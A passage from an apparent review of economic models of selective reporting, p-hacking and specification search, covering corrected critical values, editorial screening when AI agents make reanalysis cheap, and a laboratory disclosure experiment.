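*Persuasion Bias in Science*, a 2017 theoretical paper by the same three economists, compares several kinds of selection. In its model, a treatment's effect is 0 or 1 in Milan and, independently, 0 or 1 in Copenhagen. Each patient would have an outcome of 0 or 1 without treatment, and treatment adds the effect in that patient's city. The evaluator's payoff from adopting the treatment is the average effect across the two cities minus a fixed cost.

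Suppose every possibility is equally likely and the researcher tests one patient in one city. A result of 2 proves that the treatment works there. The treatment still has a 50% chance of working in the other city, so the expected average effect is 0.75. If adoption costs 0.7, the evaluator adopts only after a result of 2. The table shows what happens if the researcher manipulates the trial and the evaluator allows for it.

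| What the researcher does | Chance of a result of 2 | Expected effect after a 2 | Evaluator's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs an honest trial | 25% | 0.75 | 0.013 |
| Learns the effect in one city, then chooses where to run the trial | 38% | 0.67 | 0 |
| Learns two patients' untreated outcomes, then treats the healthier | 38% | 0.75 | 0.019 |
| Runs a trial in each city and reports the better result | 44% | 0.71 | 0.006 |

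Choosing the city lowers the evaluator's payoff because it makes a good result less representative. If the researcher knows that the treatment fails in Milan, he runs the trial in Copenhagen, so a good result there may conceal a known failure elsewhere. Choosing the healthier patient raises the evaluator's payoff, since a real effect is more likely to show up as a 2, and a 2 still proves that the treatment works in that city.

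This agrees with the paper's conclusion that an evaluator with a high cost of adoption loses from selective sampling and selective reporting but gains from selective assignment. An evaluator with a low cost can gain from selective sampling. At a cost of 0.2, she adopts even after a result of 0 in an honest trial, because the other city might still benefit. If the researcher chose the city, a result of 0 means the treatment works in neither city, so she avoids adopting it by mistake.

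*Persuasion Bias in Science* cites evidence that researchers manipulate trials in these ways. Across 111 trials of an energy-saving programme in the United States, the first sites tended to be those where the programme worked best. In medicine, investigators have held sealed envelopes up to the light to see which treatment the next patient would get. Trials with poorly concealed allocation reported effects about 40% larger, which would mislead readers who did not know which trials had the problem. Another paper with the same title tested a related game in the laboratory and found that researchers behaved as the theory predicts but evaluators did not.

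### Imitating a better data set

A receiver who sees hundreds of observations can also examine their distribution. If a company reported only its hundred best patients out of a thousand, the missing lower part of the distribution would be obvious. Gao's *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) studies a sender who drops observations so that the rest look like a complete data set from a better state. Gao finds that this imitation is the sender's best strategy when data sets are large.

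Suppose an effective treatment helps 70% of patients and a useless one helps 30%. A company tests a useless treatment on 1,000 patients, of whom about 300 improve and 700 do not. It can report all 300 successes and only 129 of the failures. The reported success rate is then about 70%, the same as for an effective treatment.

The company has run out of successes, so it cannot make the false data set any larger. A receiver who knows that the company had 1,000 patients can therefore ask for more than 429 results with a 70% success rate. In Gao's model, the amount of data submitted must likewise meet a standard, which the paper calls a "burden of proof".

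Such a standard can lead the receiver to reject an honest company with less data. Suppose half of all companies have 1,000 patients and half have 429, whether or not their treatment works. A report of 429 patients with a 70% success rate could come from a small company with an effective treatment or a large one with a useless treatment. If the prior probability that a treatment is effective is 0.3, these are 15% and 35% of all companies, so the receiver's belief stays at 0.3 and she declines. If only one company in five were large, the figures would be 24% and 14%, and her belief would rise to 0.63. How far the same evidence persuades her therefore depends on how much data other companies could have discarded.

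## Models of specification search as a strategic choice

A company that reports on every patient can still choose how to analyse the data. In a specification search, it tries several defensible analyses and reports the one whose result suits it. Anyone who repeats that analysis on the same data will get the same result, so repeating it cannot expose the search.

Suppose the company has finished a trial. It can keep every patient, drop those who missed a visit or drop those with extreme results. It can measure symptoms, quality of life or days in hospital, after three, six or twelve months. It can adjust for age, severity of illness, both or neither. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 108 possible analyses, and one more yes-or-no choice would double the number.

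Each of these choices is easy to defend. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) looked through about thirty psychology articles to see which reaction times researchers discarded. They list six definitions of "too fast" and twelve of "too slow", which make 72 combinations, and none of the definitions is necessarily wrong.

Analyses of the same patients tend to give similar results, so a useless treatment is much less likely to produce a significant result in 108 such analyses than in 108 new trials. Suppose each analysis is a one-sided test at the 5% level. In 108 independent trials, at least one test would be significant 99.6% of the time. If every pair of analyses has a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 57%, and at 0.9 it is 19%.

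With 80% power and a prior of 0.3, a significant result from a single, honestly reported test raised the receiver's belief to 0.87. If the company picked the result from 108 analyses of the same trial with a correlation of 0.9, her belief should rise only to 0.68. If it picked the result from 108 separate trials, her belief should stay at 0.30. An extra analysis therefore weakens the evidence less than an extra hidden trial does, but it needs no new patients and is much cheaper.

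### Leamer, Glaeser and the researcher's incentives

The economist Edward Leamer wrote about specification searches in the 1970s, and in 1983 he published the essay "Let's Take the Con Out of Econometrics". *Researcher Incentives and Empirical Methods* (Glaeser 2006) builds on that work. Glaeser observes that economists expect everyone else to respond to incentives, yet their statistical methods assume that researchers do not. He proposes that readers treat searching as normal behaviour and correct for it.

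Michael Lovell, another economist, proposed one correction, also in 1983. He applied the formula for the company's twenty tests to a researcher who picks the best of several independent variables. If the researcher picks the best of ten, readers should require an apparent significance level of 0.5% to keep the true level at 5%. Glaeser translates this into a t-statistic of 2.6, instead of the usual 1.65 for a one-sided test. For the best of a hundred, readers should require a t-statistic of about 3.3.

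Searching also exaggerates effect sizes, just as showing only the best of ten patients does. Glaeser complains that economists have done less to address this.

In his simple model, a researcher chooses how much effort to spend on making a result look important. If readers know how much that effort can achieve, they discount the result by exactly that amount, so they are not misled and the researcher has wasted his time, much like Henry's sender. But when a new method appears, readers may not know how far a researcher can use it to make his results look better. They then cannot tell whether a result looks important because the finding is strong or because the method is flexible, and they lose information.

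Glaeser also compares how easily a critic can expose different kinds of manipulation. If the data are public, a made-up table will soon be exposed. A fragile specification is safer for the researcher, because he can usually give some reason for it and outsiders struggle to judge the dispute. A correlation he found by trying many variables is harder still to refute, because it really is in the data. The best check is a second, independent data set, which some fields lack. Critics search too, since a researcher who wants to overturn a famous result can look for the combination of controls that makes it disappear.

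Angrist and Pischke (2010) answered Leamer in the subtitle of *The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics*, which credits better research design with "taking the con out of econometrics". Glaeser had been less sure that new designs would reduce searching. He agreed that an experiment forces researchers to state a hypothesis first, but it also lets them decide how to set up the experiment and clean the data. He worried more about instrumental variables, which economists use to isolate cause and effect. An instrument changes the suspected cause and affects the outcome only through that cause. Because there are a great many possible instruments, a researcher can try one after another.

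### Four ordinary choices

Simmons and colleagues showed that a few common research choices can produce a false finding. In one experiment, twenty students listened either to "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or to an instrumental piece, then gave their dates of birth. After adjustment for their fathers' ages, the Beatles group was almost a year and a half younger than the other group (p = 0.04). The data were real and the statistical test was standard, but a song cannot change anyone's age. The researchers obtained the result by making the kind of choices their article warns about.

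They then simulated 15,000 experiments in which nothing had any effect, starting with 20 people in each group. The table shows how often at least one analysis came out significant.

| What the researcher can choose | False positives at p < 0.05 | False positives at p < 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two related outcomes, or their average | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| Whether to add 10 people per group after a first test | 7.7% | 1.6% |
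| Whether to adjust for gender or look for a gender difference | 11.7% | 2.7% |
| Which of three experimental conditions to compare | 12.6% | 2.8% |
| The first two choices together | 14.4% | 3.3% |
| The first three together | 30.9% | 8.4% |
| All four together | 60.7% | 21.5% |

With all four choices open, the researcher can combine them in at least 72 ways. Seventy-two independent tests would produce a false positive about 98% of the time, but these analyses overlap, which lowers the rate to 60.7%. About 18 independent tests would give that rate, so this researcher, with only one experiment, comes close to the company with twenty outcomes described at the start.

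Simmons and colleagues suggest that authors disclose these choices. Authors who exclude observations or adjust for another variable should also report the result without the exclusion or adjustment. They should list every outcome they measured and every condition they ran, and they should set the rule for ending data collection before they begin collecting data.

### A critical value that allows for the response

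Journals could instead demand stronger results. If researchers usually make four attempts, they could divide the 5% significance level by four. But a stricter standard makes each attempt more likely to fail, so researchers will make more attempts, and the correction will be too small. McCloskey and Michaillat (2020), in *Incentive-Compatible Critical Values*, look for a standard that still works after researchers respond to it.

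In their model, a significant result earns a researcher more than an insignificant one. He collects a sample, tests it and may then collect another. At the end, he reports his best result. His time may run out at any point, for instance because he loses his funding or another team publishes first. He completes any given sample in time with probability γ. Since another attempt can only help him, he continues until he gets a significant result or runs out of time.

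Let s be the chance that a useless treatment passes one test. The researcher goes on to another sample only if he finished the last one and it failed, which has probability γ(1 − s). He therefore starts 1/(1 − γ(1 − s)) samples on average, and the false-positive rate among reported studies is

s / (1 − γ(1 − s)).

McCloskey and Michaillat estimate γ from the share of studies that began but never produced results. In 249 social-science studies, that share was between 9% and 27%, depending on how they counted studies that nobody wrote up. Medical studies gave similar figures, so McCloskey and Michaillat set γ at 80%. With that value and the usual 5% test, researchers start 4.2 samples on average, and 21% of reported studies of useless treatments come out significant.

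A journal that divided 5% by 4.2 would require p < 0.012. Researchers would respond by starting 4.8 samples on average, and the false-positive rate would be 5.7%. If the journal repeated the correction with the new average, it would get 5.03%, and further rounds would bring the rate as close to 5% as it liked. The required level settles at a fixed point, where the correction already matches the amount of searching it causes. For a target rate α, McCloskey and Michaillat find it by setting the false-positive rate equal to α and solving for s:

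s = α(1 − γ) / (1 − αγ).

With α at 5% and γ at 80%, s is 1.04%, about a fifth of the target. The critical value then rises from 1.96 to 2.57 for a two-sided test and from 1.65 to 2.31 for a one-sided test. The published version, *Critical Values Robust to P-hacking* (2024), also recommends using one fifth of the target significance level. For values of γ consistent with the data, the two-sided critical value lies between 2.46 and 2.83.

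For a receiver with a prior of 0.3, this standard corrects most of the distortion from this kind of search. Suppose one sample has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% level. If researchers search and journals keep that level, a significant result should raise her belief to 0.66. With the critical value of 2.57, it should raise her belief to 0.88, about the same as one honest study at the 5% level. She will miss a few more real effects, since an effective treatment passes in 88% of reported studies instead of 95%.

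The model assumes independent samples, but McCloskey and Michaillat prove that the critical value also works for many specification searches. It works whenever failing the earlier tests does not make a useless treatment more likely to pass the next one. Positively correlated test statistics meet this condition, because failure in one analysis makes failure in a similar one more likely.

However, this proof holds γ fixed, and the 80% figure describes whole studies. A researcher who already has the data is far more likely than that to finish one more regression, so γ should be higher and the standard stricter. Simulations by Simmons and colleagues show how much this can matter. A test at the 1% level keeps false positives below 5% when the researcher has any one of the four choices they studied, or the first two together, but the rate rises to 8.4% with three choices and 21.5% with all four.

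The model also implies that readers should care how many samples a researcher drew. If the effect is real and each test has 80% power, he needs only 1.2 samples on average, compared with 4.2 if there is no effect. A long search therefore suggests that the effect is absent or the tests are weak, but the researcher has no reason to report how many samples he drew.

### Fast and slow p-hacking

Uri Simonsohn, who co-wrote *False-Positive Psychology*, later distinguished fast p-hacking from slow p-hacking. In fast p-hacking, the p-value changes a lot from one attempt to the next, as when a researcher discards a failed experiment and runs it again. In slow p-hacking, it changes a little at a time, as when the researcher moves the cutoff for outliers or regroups ages until a p-value of 0.07 falls below 0.05. A specification search can be either, because switching to a different outcome may change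 the result a lot, while moving a cutoff slightly usually will not.

Cai, Pernoud and Xu (2026), in *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?*, model two costly choices open to a researcher who has an estimate of an effect and knows that journals prefer significant results. He can draw new, independent estimates, each at a higher cost than the last. He can also adjust an estimate or its standard error, at a cost that rises faster and faster with the size of the adjustment.

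Suppose journals publish every significant positive result and half of all others. The researcher in this model assumes there is no effect, so he expects a new draw to be significant and positive 2.5% of the time. Such a draw would raise his chance of publication from 50% to 100%, so he redraws only if the cost is less than 1.25% of the value of publication. He adjusts an estimate only when it is already close to the significance threshold, because a larger adjustment would cost too much.

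The effect on the published literature depends on how selective journals are. Suppose the true effect is 1, every estimate has a standard error of 1 and an estimate above 1.96 counts as significant. The table gives the average published estimate if researchers do nothing, if they push any estimate between 1.46 and 1.96 up to 1.96, or if they draw a second estimate when the first is insignificant and go back to the first when the second is also insignificant.

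| What researchers do | Journals publish only significant results | Journals also publish half of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Report the first estimate | 2.49 | 1.22 |
| Slow p-hacking | 2.24 | 1.33 |
| Fast p-hacking | 2.49 | 1.54 |

When journals publish only significant results, the honest estimates they publish are those that came out very high by chance. Slow p-hacking adds many estimates of exactly 1.96, which are also too high, but by less. When journals also publish insignificant results, slow p-hacking replaces some estimates that were closer to the truth, which pulls the average away from it. With these numbers, slow p-hacking brings the average closer to the truth only if journals publish fewer than about 8% of insignificant results.

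Fast p-hacking never reduces the upward bias in the average published estimate. It replaces an insignificant estimate, which would have pulled the average down, with a new draw that passes the threshold and has the same distribution as any other significant result. If journals publish only significant results, the replacement doesn't change the average.

Cai and colleagues prove that these patterns hold generally. Slow p-hacking increases the bias in published estimates when journals are not very selective and reduces it when they are selective enough. Fast p-hacking increases the bias whenever researchers use it, although the increase shrinks towards zero as journals become more selective. Banning fast p-hacking would therefore never increase the bias, but banning slow p-hacking would increase it in fields where journals are very selective.

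Cai and colleagues apply a version of the model to two bodies of research. The first is on "nudges", changes in how options are presented that are meant to steer people's choices. Many t-statistics in this research lie just above 1.96, as they would after slow p-hacking. The average published effect is 0.53 standard deviations. They estimate that it would have been 0.96 with selective journals but no p-hacking, and 0.17 without either. By these estimates, p-hacking removed 54% of the bias. In the second body of research, on whether development aid promotes economic growth, they estimate that p-hacking added 27% to the bias.

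These percentages depend heavily on assumptions. Cai and colleagues assume that true effects follow a normal distribution and are unrelated to the precision of the studies. They allow researchers only one extra draw and use the most significant estimate from each study. The figure of 0.96 also has a standard error of 0.18. Cai and colleagues call the evidence suggestive, and it is stronger evidence that both outcomes are plausible than of how large either one is.

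P-hacking can reduce the average bias of published estimates and still make a single paper less reliable. In the example, slow p-hacking raises the chance that a useless treatment gets a significant result from 2.5% to 7.2%. If a receiver starts with a belief of 0.3 that the treatment works, a significant result should raise it to 0.74 without p-hacking but only to 0.66 with it. P-hacking that misleads a doctor reading one article could therefore still help someone averaging a whole literature. Cai and colleagues stress that their results concern only the bias of published estimates, and that p-hacking can still increase false positives and damage trust.

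### When a search is useful to the reader

Glaeser claims that "the optimal amount of data mining is not zero". He imagines a planner who controls a group of researchers and whose only goal is for the public to learn what causes some outcome. There are many possible causes, and writing up a result takes time.

Suppose a test takes one day and writing a paper takes nine. Half of the candidate causes matter, and a test gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. In 200 days, researchers who write up everything can test 20 causes, and about ten will appear to matter. If they write up only the positive results, each one takes an average of two days of testing and nine of writing, so the public learns of about 18 apparent causes. In both cases 10% of the apparent causes are false, so readers need the same degree of scepticism.

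The advantage disappears if writing up a result takes almost no effort. The argument also depends on each test examining a different cause. Glaeser accepts that withholding failures usually does harm when all the researchers test the same cause. A specification search normally tests a single cause. The 108 analyses of one trial, for example, all bear on whether the treatment works.

Readers must also know how the researchers chose what to report. Glaeser's planner fixes the rule in advance, and the public knows how often to expect a positive result. Readers of a real article rarely know how many analyses the researchers ran, since even the researchers may not have counted them.

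Where exploration matters most, McCloskey and Michaillat prefer their critical values to pre-analysis plans, in which researchers commit to an analysis before seeing the data. A plan rules out unexpected discoveries and is hard to write for data the researcher already knows well. It also doesn't stop someone from carrying out the same plan on several samples and reporting only one of the results. Critical values let researchers explore as much as they like, as long as the result is strong enough, but the published estimates are still too large.

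### Searching without meaning to

All these models describe a researcher who is aware of what he is doing. Simmons et al. doubt that this is typical. They blame uncertainty about the right analysis and the wish for a significant result, and they cite a large literature showing that people readily interpret ambiguous facts in their own favour. Many of their colleagues believed that checking the data before deciding whether to collect more had only a trivial effect on false positives. Glaeser adds that researchers can also bias the collection of data without being aware of it.

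A researcher can search without running a second test. Suppose he plots two independent outcomes, sees that the treated patients did better on one, and tests only that one. He can truthfully say he ran a single test. But if he would have tested the other outcome had it looked better, his false-positive rate is the same as if he had tested both and reported the better result.

How much the receiver should believe depends on which results the researcher would have reported if the data had come out differently, not on his motives. Those results are the same whether he planned the search or talked himself into it. McCloskey and Michaillat's stopping rule also fits a researcher who deceives himself. If he takes an insignificant result as a sign that something is wrong with the analysis, and a significant one as a sign that he has fixed it, he will stop at the same point as someone who knowingly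 searches for significance.

A researcher's intentions affect which remedies work. Simmons and colleagues assume that most researchers want to be honest, and a researcher who does will report the result with the excluded data included if a journal asks for it. They concede that their rules will not stop someone who sets out to deceive. Such a researcher can leave an outcome off the list of those measured, and nobody who reruns the reported analysis will notice.

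## What the models predict when another trial costs almost nothing

In most of the models so far, a sender stops searching when another attempt would cost more than it is worth to him. An AI agent can rerun an analysis with different choices in minutes, which almost removes the cost of another analysis but not the cost of treating another patient.

### Each model at zero cost

The table shows what happens in the running example, or in the prosecutor's version of it, as the cost of a trial approaches zero.

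| What the sender can do | Chance of success | Receiver's right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Run trials in public | 60% | 70% |
| Run any number of private trials of fixed accuracy, with a sceptical receiver | 0% | 70% |
| The same, with a naive receiver | 100% | 30% |
| Design any number of private trials | 30% | 100% |
| Design private trials up to a number the receiver knows | 60% | 70% |
| Design private trials up to a number she does not know | 30% to 60% | 70% to 100% |

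In public, the sender no longer gives up when he falls behind, so he gets his full commitment payoff.

When trials are private and their accuracy is fixed, the receiver has to require more favourable results as the cost of a trial falls. Under Felgenhauer and Schulte's limit, the number must exceed 0.3 divided by that cost, measured as a share of the prize. She needs more than 30 favourable results if a trial costs 1% of the prize, and more than 300 if it costs 0.1%. If trials cost nothing, no number is enough.

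A prosecutor who designs his own private investigations has to make them more accurate as they get cheaper. When an investigation costs 0.1% of the prize, he can let only one innocent defendant in a thousand fail the test, so almost everyone the judge convicts is guilty. This assumes he can make an investigation as accurate as he likes. An agent that reanalyses the same noisy data can't do that, so the second and third rows describe cheap analysis better than the fourth.

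In Henry's model, the company plans more trials as they get cheaper. The doctor can work out how many it ran, so her belief approaches the truth even if the accuracy of each trial is fixed.

The last two rows come from Dai and colleagues, in whose model private trials are already free but limited in number, like the tests on the blood sample. The prosecutor can still use up all the tests if the judge knows how many there are, but if she does not know, he may be left with only 30%. Software rarely has such a natural limit, so an agent's user would find it hard to prove that no analysis is missing.

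### Ten analyses, then fifty

Suppose one hypothesis in ten is true, and each analysis has a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power. A researcher tries one analysis after another and reports the first significant result. With only one analysis allowed, 64% of these reports are true. With up to ten, the share falls to about 22%, and with up to fifty, to about 11%, close to the 10% of hypotheses that are true.

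Pollanen (2026), in *The Certainty Bound*, gives a general formula. Let α be the false-positive rate of one analysis, β the chance that it misses a real effect, and m the largest number of analyses the researcher can try. After each insignificant result, he publishes it and stops with probability q, and otherwise tries again. The chances that he ends up publishing a significant result are

- if the hypothesis is false: A = α(1 − s₀^m)/(1 − s₀), where s₀ = (1 − α)(1 − q);
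- if it is true: B = (1 − β)(1 − s₁^m)/(1 − s₁), where s₁ = β(1 − q).

If the prior is π, the share of positive reports that are true is πB/(πB + (1 − π)A). In the figures above, he never publishes a failure, so q = 0 and A = 1 − 0.95^m, the same formula as for the company with twenty outcomes.

Pollanen's formula is exact only if the analyses are independent, and analyses of the same data set are not. The table compares independent analyses with one-sided tests where every pair has a correlation of 0.9.

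| Analyses available | Independent: false-positive rate | Independent: true share of positive reports | Correlated: false-positive rate | Correlated: true share of positive reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 64% | 5% | 64% |
| 10 | 40% | 22% | 12% | 47% |
| 50 | 92% | 11% | 17% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 10% | 26% | 30% |

Pollanen notes that the eventual fall to the prior requires only that a long enough search is certain to produce a false positive, so it can happen without independence. But the table shows how much independence affects the speed of the fall, since a thousand closely related analyses of one trial do less damage than ten separate trials with the failures left out.

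The share of positive reports that are true also stays above the prior if researchers sometimes publish their failures, as Pollanen thinks they do in most real fields. If they stop and publish after each failure with probability q = 20%, and there is no limit on independent analyses, 34% of positive reports are true. The false-positive rate is then 21%, the same as in McCloskey and Michaillat's model, because stopping to publish a failure has the same effect as running out of time. But researchers have less reason to stop at a failure when another attempt takes almost no effort, and if q falls to 5%, only 18% of positive reports are true.

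The cost of testing in genetics has already collapsed. Early studies tested a few candidate genes at the 5% level, and on Pollanen's assumptions only 17% of their positive findings were true. Genome-wide studies test about a million variants but require p < 0.00000005, and he estimates that 99.4% of their positive findings are true, even though he assumes that only one variant in 100,000 has an effect. The correction works because everyone knows roughly how many variants there are to test, whereas a journal doesn't know how many analyses an economist might try.

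### Requirements that rise with the search

A journal might respond by asking for more robustness checks, which repeat an analysis with different choices to see whether the result holds. Sekeres shows in *Optimal Editorial Screening Under Cheap Testing* that any fixed number of favourable checks becomes worthless if the author selects them from enough independent tests.

In the running example, suppose the receiver asks for five favourable results. If the sender ran only five trials, these results should raise her belief from 0.3 to 0.97. If he had ten trials to choose from, her belief should rise to 0.73, and if he had twenty, to 0.36. If he had fifty, it should stay at 0.3.

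A requirement that grows with the number of trials works much better. If she asks for favourable results from half of the trials he can run, 10 out of 20 should raise her belief to 0.90, and 25 out of 50 should raise it to 0.99. A useless treatment succeeds in about 30% of trials, so it becomes less likely to reach half as the number of trials grows. The collapse is also limited if only a few reasonable tests exist. If there are 10, five favourable results should still bring her belief to 0.73, even when testing is free.

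Fishman and Sekeres (2026) develop this idea in a working paper, *Editorial Screening when Science is Cheap*, which dyb summarises in detail in a blog post of the same title. In their model, a journal announces in advance how likely it is to accept each possible set of results. A researcher does not know at first whether the effect he is studying is absent, moderate or very large. He pays a fixed cost for each test and sees a p-value, which is correlated with the previous one, then decides whether to run another. When he stops, he submits whichever results give him the best chance of acceptance, and the editor cannot tell what he left out.

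Fishman and Sekeres prove that no acceptance rule can separate real effects from false ones better than the information in the submitted results allows. If the number of submitted results grows more slowly than the number of tests the researcher can afford, the editor loses her ability to tell real effects from false ones. She can get close to the best possible rule by requiring a number of significant results that is inversely proportional to the cost of a test. Felgenhauer and Schulte's limit grows at the same rate. A stricter p-value threshold alone does worse, because it leads researchers to search longer without showing the editor more.

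To estimate how far the requirement would have to rise, Fishman and Sekeres timed an agent that reproduced a paper's main analysis in 14 minutes. The fastest human team in a set of comparable reanalyses took 40 hours, so they estimated that the time needed had fallen by a factor of about 172. In their model, which they fitted to 103 economics papers, a journal that now expects 50 checks would need nearly 7,000 to keep the share of false discoveries at 5%. According to dyb, they use the figure to argue that counting checks no longer makes sense and that journals should audit a full list of analyses fixed in advance, not to propose the higher requirement.

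The figure of 7,000 depends heavily on uncertain estimates. The cost ratio comes from a single timing, and it would be larger if it were based on the average human reanalysis, which took 13 days. Fishman and Sekeres also estimate that neighbouring checks are only weakly correlated, so each counts as about 85% of an independent one. Yet 65% of the variation in their results lies between papers. Some of that must reflect real differences between effects, but some may be chance error shared by every analysis of the same data, which further checks on those data cannot remove.

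Sekeres cautions that the result assumes a journal can commit to its rule, which registries and journals can only sometimes arrange. An editor who has announced a demanding standard may still want to accept an exciting paper that misses it. The theory also assumes that the hypothesis and the set of tests are sufficiently fixed, but a real author can look at the data and then choose a hypothesis that passes most of the tests.

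He therefore studies an editor who picks tests at random from a list fixed before anyone saw the results. With the same 5% false-positive rate, 80% power and prior of 0.1, one favourable random test raises the probability that the claim is true to 64%, even if the results the author selected no longer provide any evidence. Two favourable tests raise it to 97% if they are independent, but only to 72% if their correlation is 0.9. The editor must be able to commit here too, because an author who could predict or renegotiate her choice of tests would be selecting the evidence again.

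### One experiment in 2,430 versions

Experiments on AI agents come closest to the case where another trial costs nothing, because collecting the data is cheap as well as analyzing it. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) compares them with two other kinds of research. Experiments on people leave the researcher many choices, but each new version takes money and time. Standard tests of machine-learning systems are cheap to repeat, but their fixed test questions and scoring rules leave fewer choices. Experiments on AI agents also leave many choices, and running another version takes only "seconds and pennies".

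Vaccaro shows the effect with a simulation of anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number mentioned beforehand (the anchor). She ran 2,430 versions that differed in the AI model, its general instructions, the question, the size and presentation of the anchor, and the treatment of outliers. Some versions showed strong anchoring like that seen in people, some showed none and some showed the reverse. A researcher could pick three models that all showed anchoring and present them as proof that the result was robust.

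New data may not expose this kind of selection. If a prompt reliably produces anchoring, running it again will produce the same result. But it would be a mistake to generalise from that prompt to AI models as a whole. The same problem arises when a researcher who knows that a treatment works in Copenhagen but not in Milan runs the trial in Copenhagen.

Vaccaro ran and showed all 2,430 versions that her list allowed, but she chose the list herself, and ten more prompts would have made it much longer. Registering one version in advance is a weaker safeguard here than in experiments on people, because a researcher can cheaply try the others first. Vaccaro therefore proposes a registration form on which researchers report how many prompts and models they tried beforehand and whether early results influenced the final hypothesis.

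### When full reporting is cheap too

Cheap computation also helps the receiver. A multiverse analysis runs many defensible versions of a study and shows the whole range of results. The blog post *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026) calls it trivial to turn any paper into a multiverse analysis with a coding agent. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), agents checked the robustness of ten management papers for $28 to $96 each, with a median of $56.

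If the data are public, the receiver can run the untried or unreported analyses herself. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) used AI agents to do this for 324 papers. Among the claims that the agents could reproduce and whose original specification they could identify, the average share of results supporting a claim was 81% with the paper's own specification, 64% when the agents changed one choice, and 47% when they changed three or more. In 42% of cases, the authors had not discussed the choices that the agents considered most threatening to the claim. A low share does not prove a claim false, since some alternative analyses may be worse than the original.

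Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, argue that an agent that can produce a supporting analysis for almost nothing can attempt a refutation for the same price. Authors then have less excuse for omitting attempted refutations. In terms of the disclosure models, the receiver can infer more from an author's silence when she knows that a full report would have cost him about $56.

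She may still not learn how many analyses he ran. *Phantom Evidence* notes that disclosing them takes little effort but may hurt an honest author in review, because a competitor who says nothing about his own search looks better. It recommends that journals not hold disclosure against authors, and that they treat any reported number of analyses as a minimum.

*The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) models an editor who uses the amount of work in a submission to distinguish strong researchers from weak ones. As drafting gets easier, weak researchers can produce larger submissions. Strong researchers can still stand out by producing even more, but reviewers then have to spend their limited time checking the extra material.

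### New data stay expensive

Even a report of every analysis cannot contain more information than the data behind it. If all the analyses of a trial are equally good and every pair has a correlation of 0.9, averaging an unlimited number of them removes only a tenth of the variance of a single result. The company could get the same precision from one analysis of a trial with 11% more patients.

The difference is larger if the researcher selects the best result. With fifty correlated analyses and a prior of 0.1, a positive report was true 39% of the time. Giving him 950 more analyses lowered that figure to 30%. Requiring a second independent trial instead, with a significant result in both, raised it to nearly 80%, even if he searched through fifty analyses each time. This assumes he can't hide further trials, but each of those would need new patients, so cost still limits how many he can run.

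*As AI Lowers the Cost of Research* therefore predicts that hard-to-collect data and the capacity for fieldwork will become relatively more valuable. Fa and Culjak reach a similar conclusion about biology. They describe POPPER, an agent system that tests hypotheses in sequence and combines the results as e-values. But POPPER works on existing databases, so it cannot run an experiment to decide between two explanations that fit the same data.

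Researchers can also hold out some of the data they already have. In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, Shin (2026) lets agents search for better ways to combine economic forecasts, logs the search, and then evaluates the methods on data held out until the search is over. The held-out data can reveal a method that succeeded only by chance in the original sample. This advantage is lost if the researcher can search again and keep the method that does best on the held-out data, because each new look is then another hidden trial.

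## Laboratory experiments with people who send and read selected evidence

When private trials of fixed accuracy are free, the sender in the running example always persuades a naive receiver and never persuades a sceptical one. Experiments can show which kind of receiver real people resemble, because the experimenter can work out what the receiver should have believed.

### One letter out of fifty

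*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment with 414 students at Columbia and New York University. An urn is red or yellow with equal probability. In the red urn, 45% of the balls are marked A, 25% B, 20% C and 10% D. The yellow urn has these percentages in reverse order. The sender sees the urn's colour and the letters on a number of balls drawn from it. He shows the receiver some of these balls, and she states the probability that the urn is red.

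The sender earned $1.20 multiplied by that probability, so he always wanted her to think the urn was red. The receiver could win $0.90, and a more accurate guess gave her a better chance of winning. Students kept the same role for 30 rounds but changed partners each time. After every round, both players saw the urn's colour and all the balls the sender could have shown. The average student earned $30.51, including $10 for turning up.

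The sender could show at most one ball or at most three, depending on the version of the game. His presample contained either that same number of balls, ten balls or fifty, which made six versions. Each student played one version, and everyone knew the limit and the size of the presample. In the equilibrium that Farina and colleagues test, the sender shows his best letters whatever the colour of the urn, and the receiver allows for this. The table applies Bayes' rule to the best possible report.

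| Balls the sender drew | Correct belief in red after one A | Correct belief in red after three As |
|---|---|---|
| Only those shown | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

Three As out of ten draws are still strong evidence, because a yellow urn produces at least three As only 7% of the time. With fifty draws, it produces at least three 89% of the time.

### Most senders select, but some hold back

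Over the last 15 rounds, 56% of senders followed the predicted strategy exactly at least 80% of the time. Senders who could show their whole presample left out about a third of it, somewhat more than the theory allows. Senders with ten or fifty balls to choose from almost always showed as many as they could, because they could show a good letter in place of a bad one.

In the version with three balls out of fifty, however, 17% of senders showed their best letters when the urn was red but often showed poor ones when it was yellow, although they nearly always had better letters. These senders, whom Farina and colleagues call deception-averse, earned about 51 points a round, compared with 65 for those who selected as predicted, a difference of about 17 cents.

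These senders made the letters more informative than the theory predicts. The next table measures information by the correlation between the urn's colour and the receiver's guess. The middle column shows the correlation a receiver could have achieved by responding perfectly to how senders actually behaved.

| Balls shown and drawn | Predicted | Available from the senders' choices | Achieved by receivers |
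|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 1 of 10 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 1 of 50 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 3 of 10 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 3 of 50 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

With one ball out of fifty, receivers learned more than they would have if every sender had selected, even though they read the evidence imperfectly. This may not carry over to research, because these senders knew the colour of the urn and so knew when a good letter would mislead. A researcher who does not know whether a treatment works can show his best results without thinking that he is deceiving anyone. He also usually has more at stake than the senders' 17 cents.

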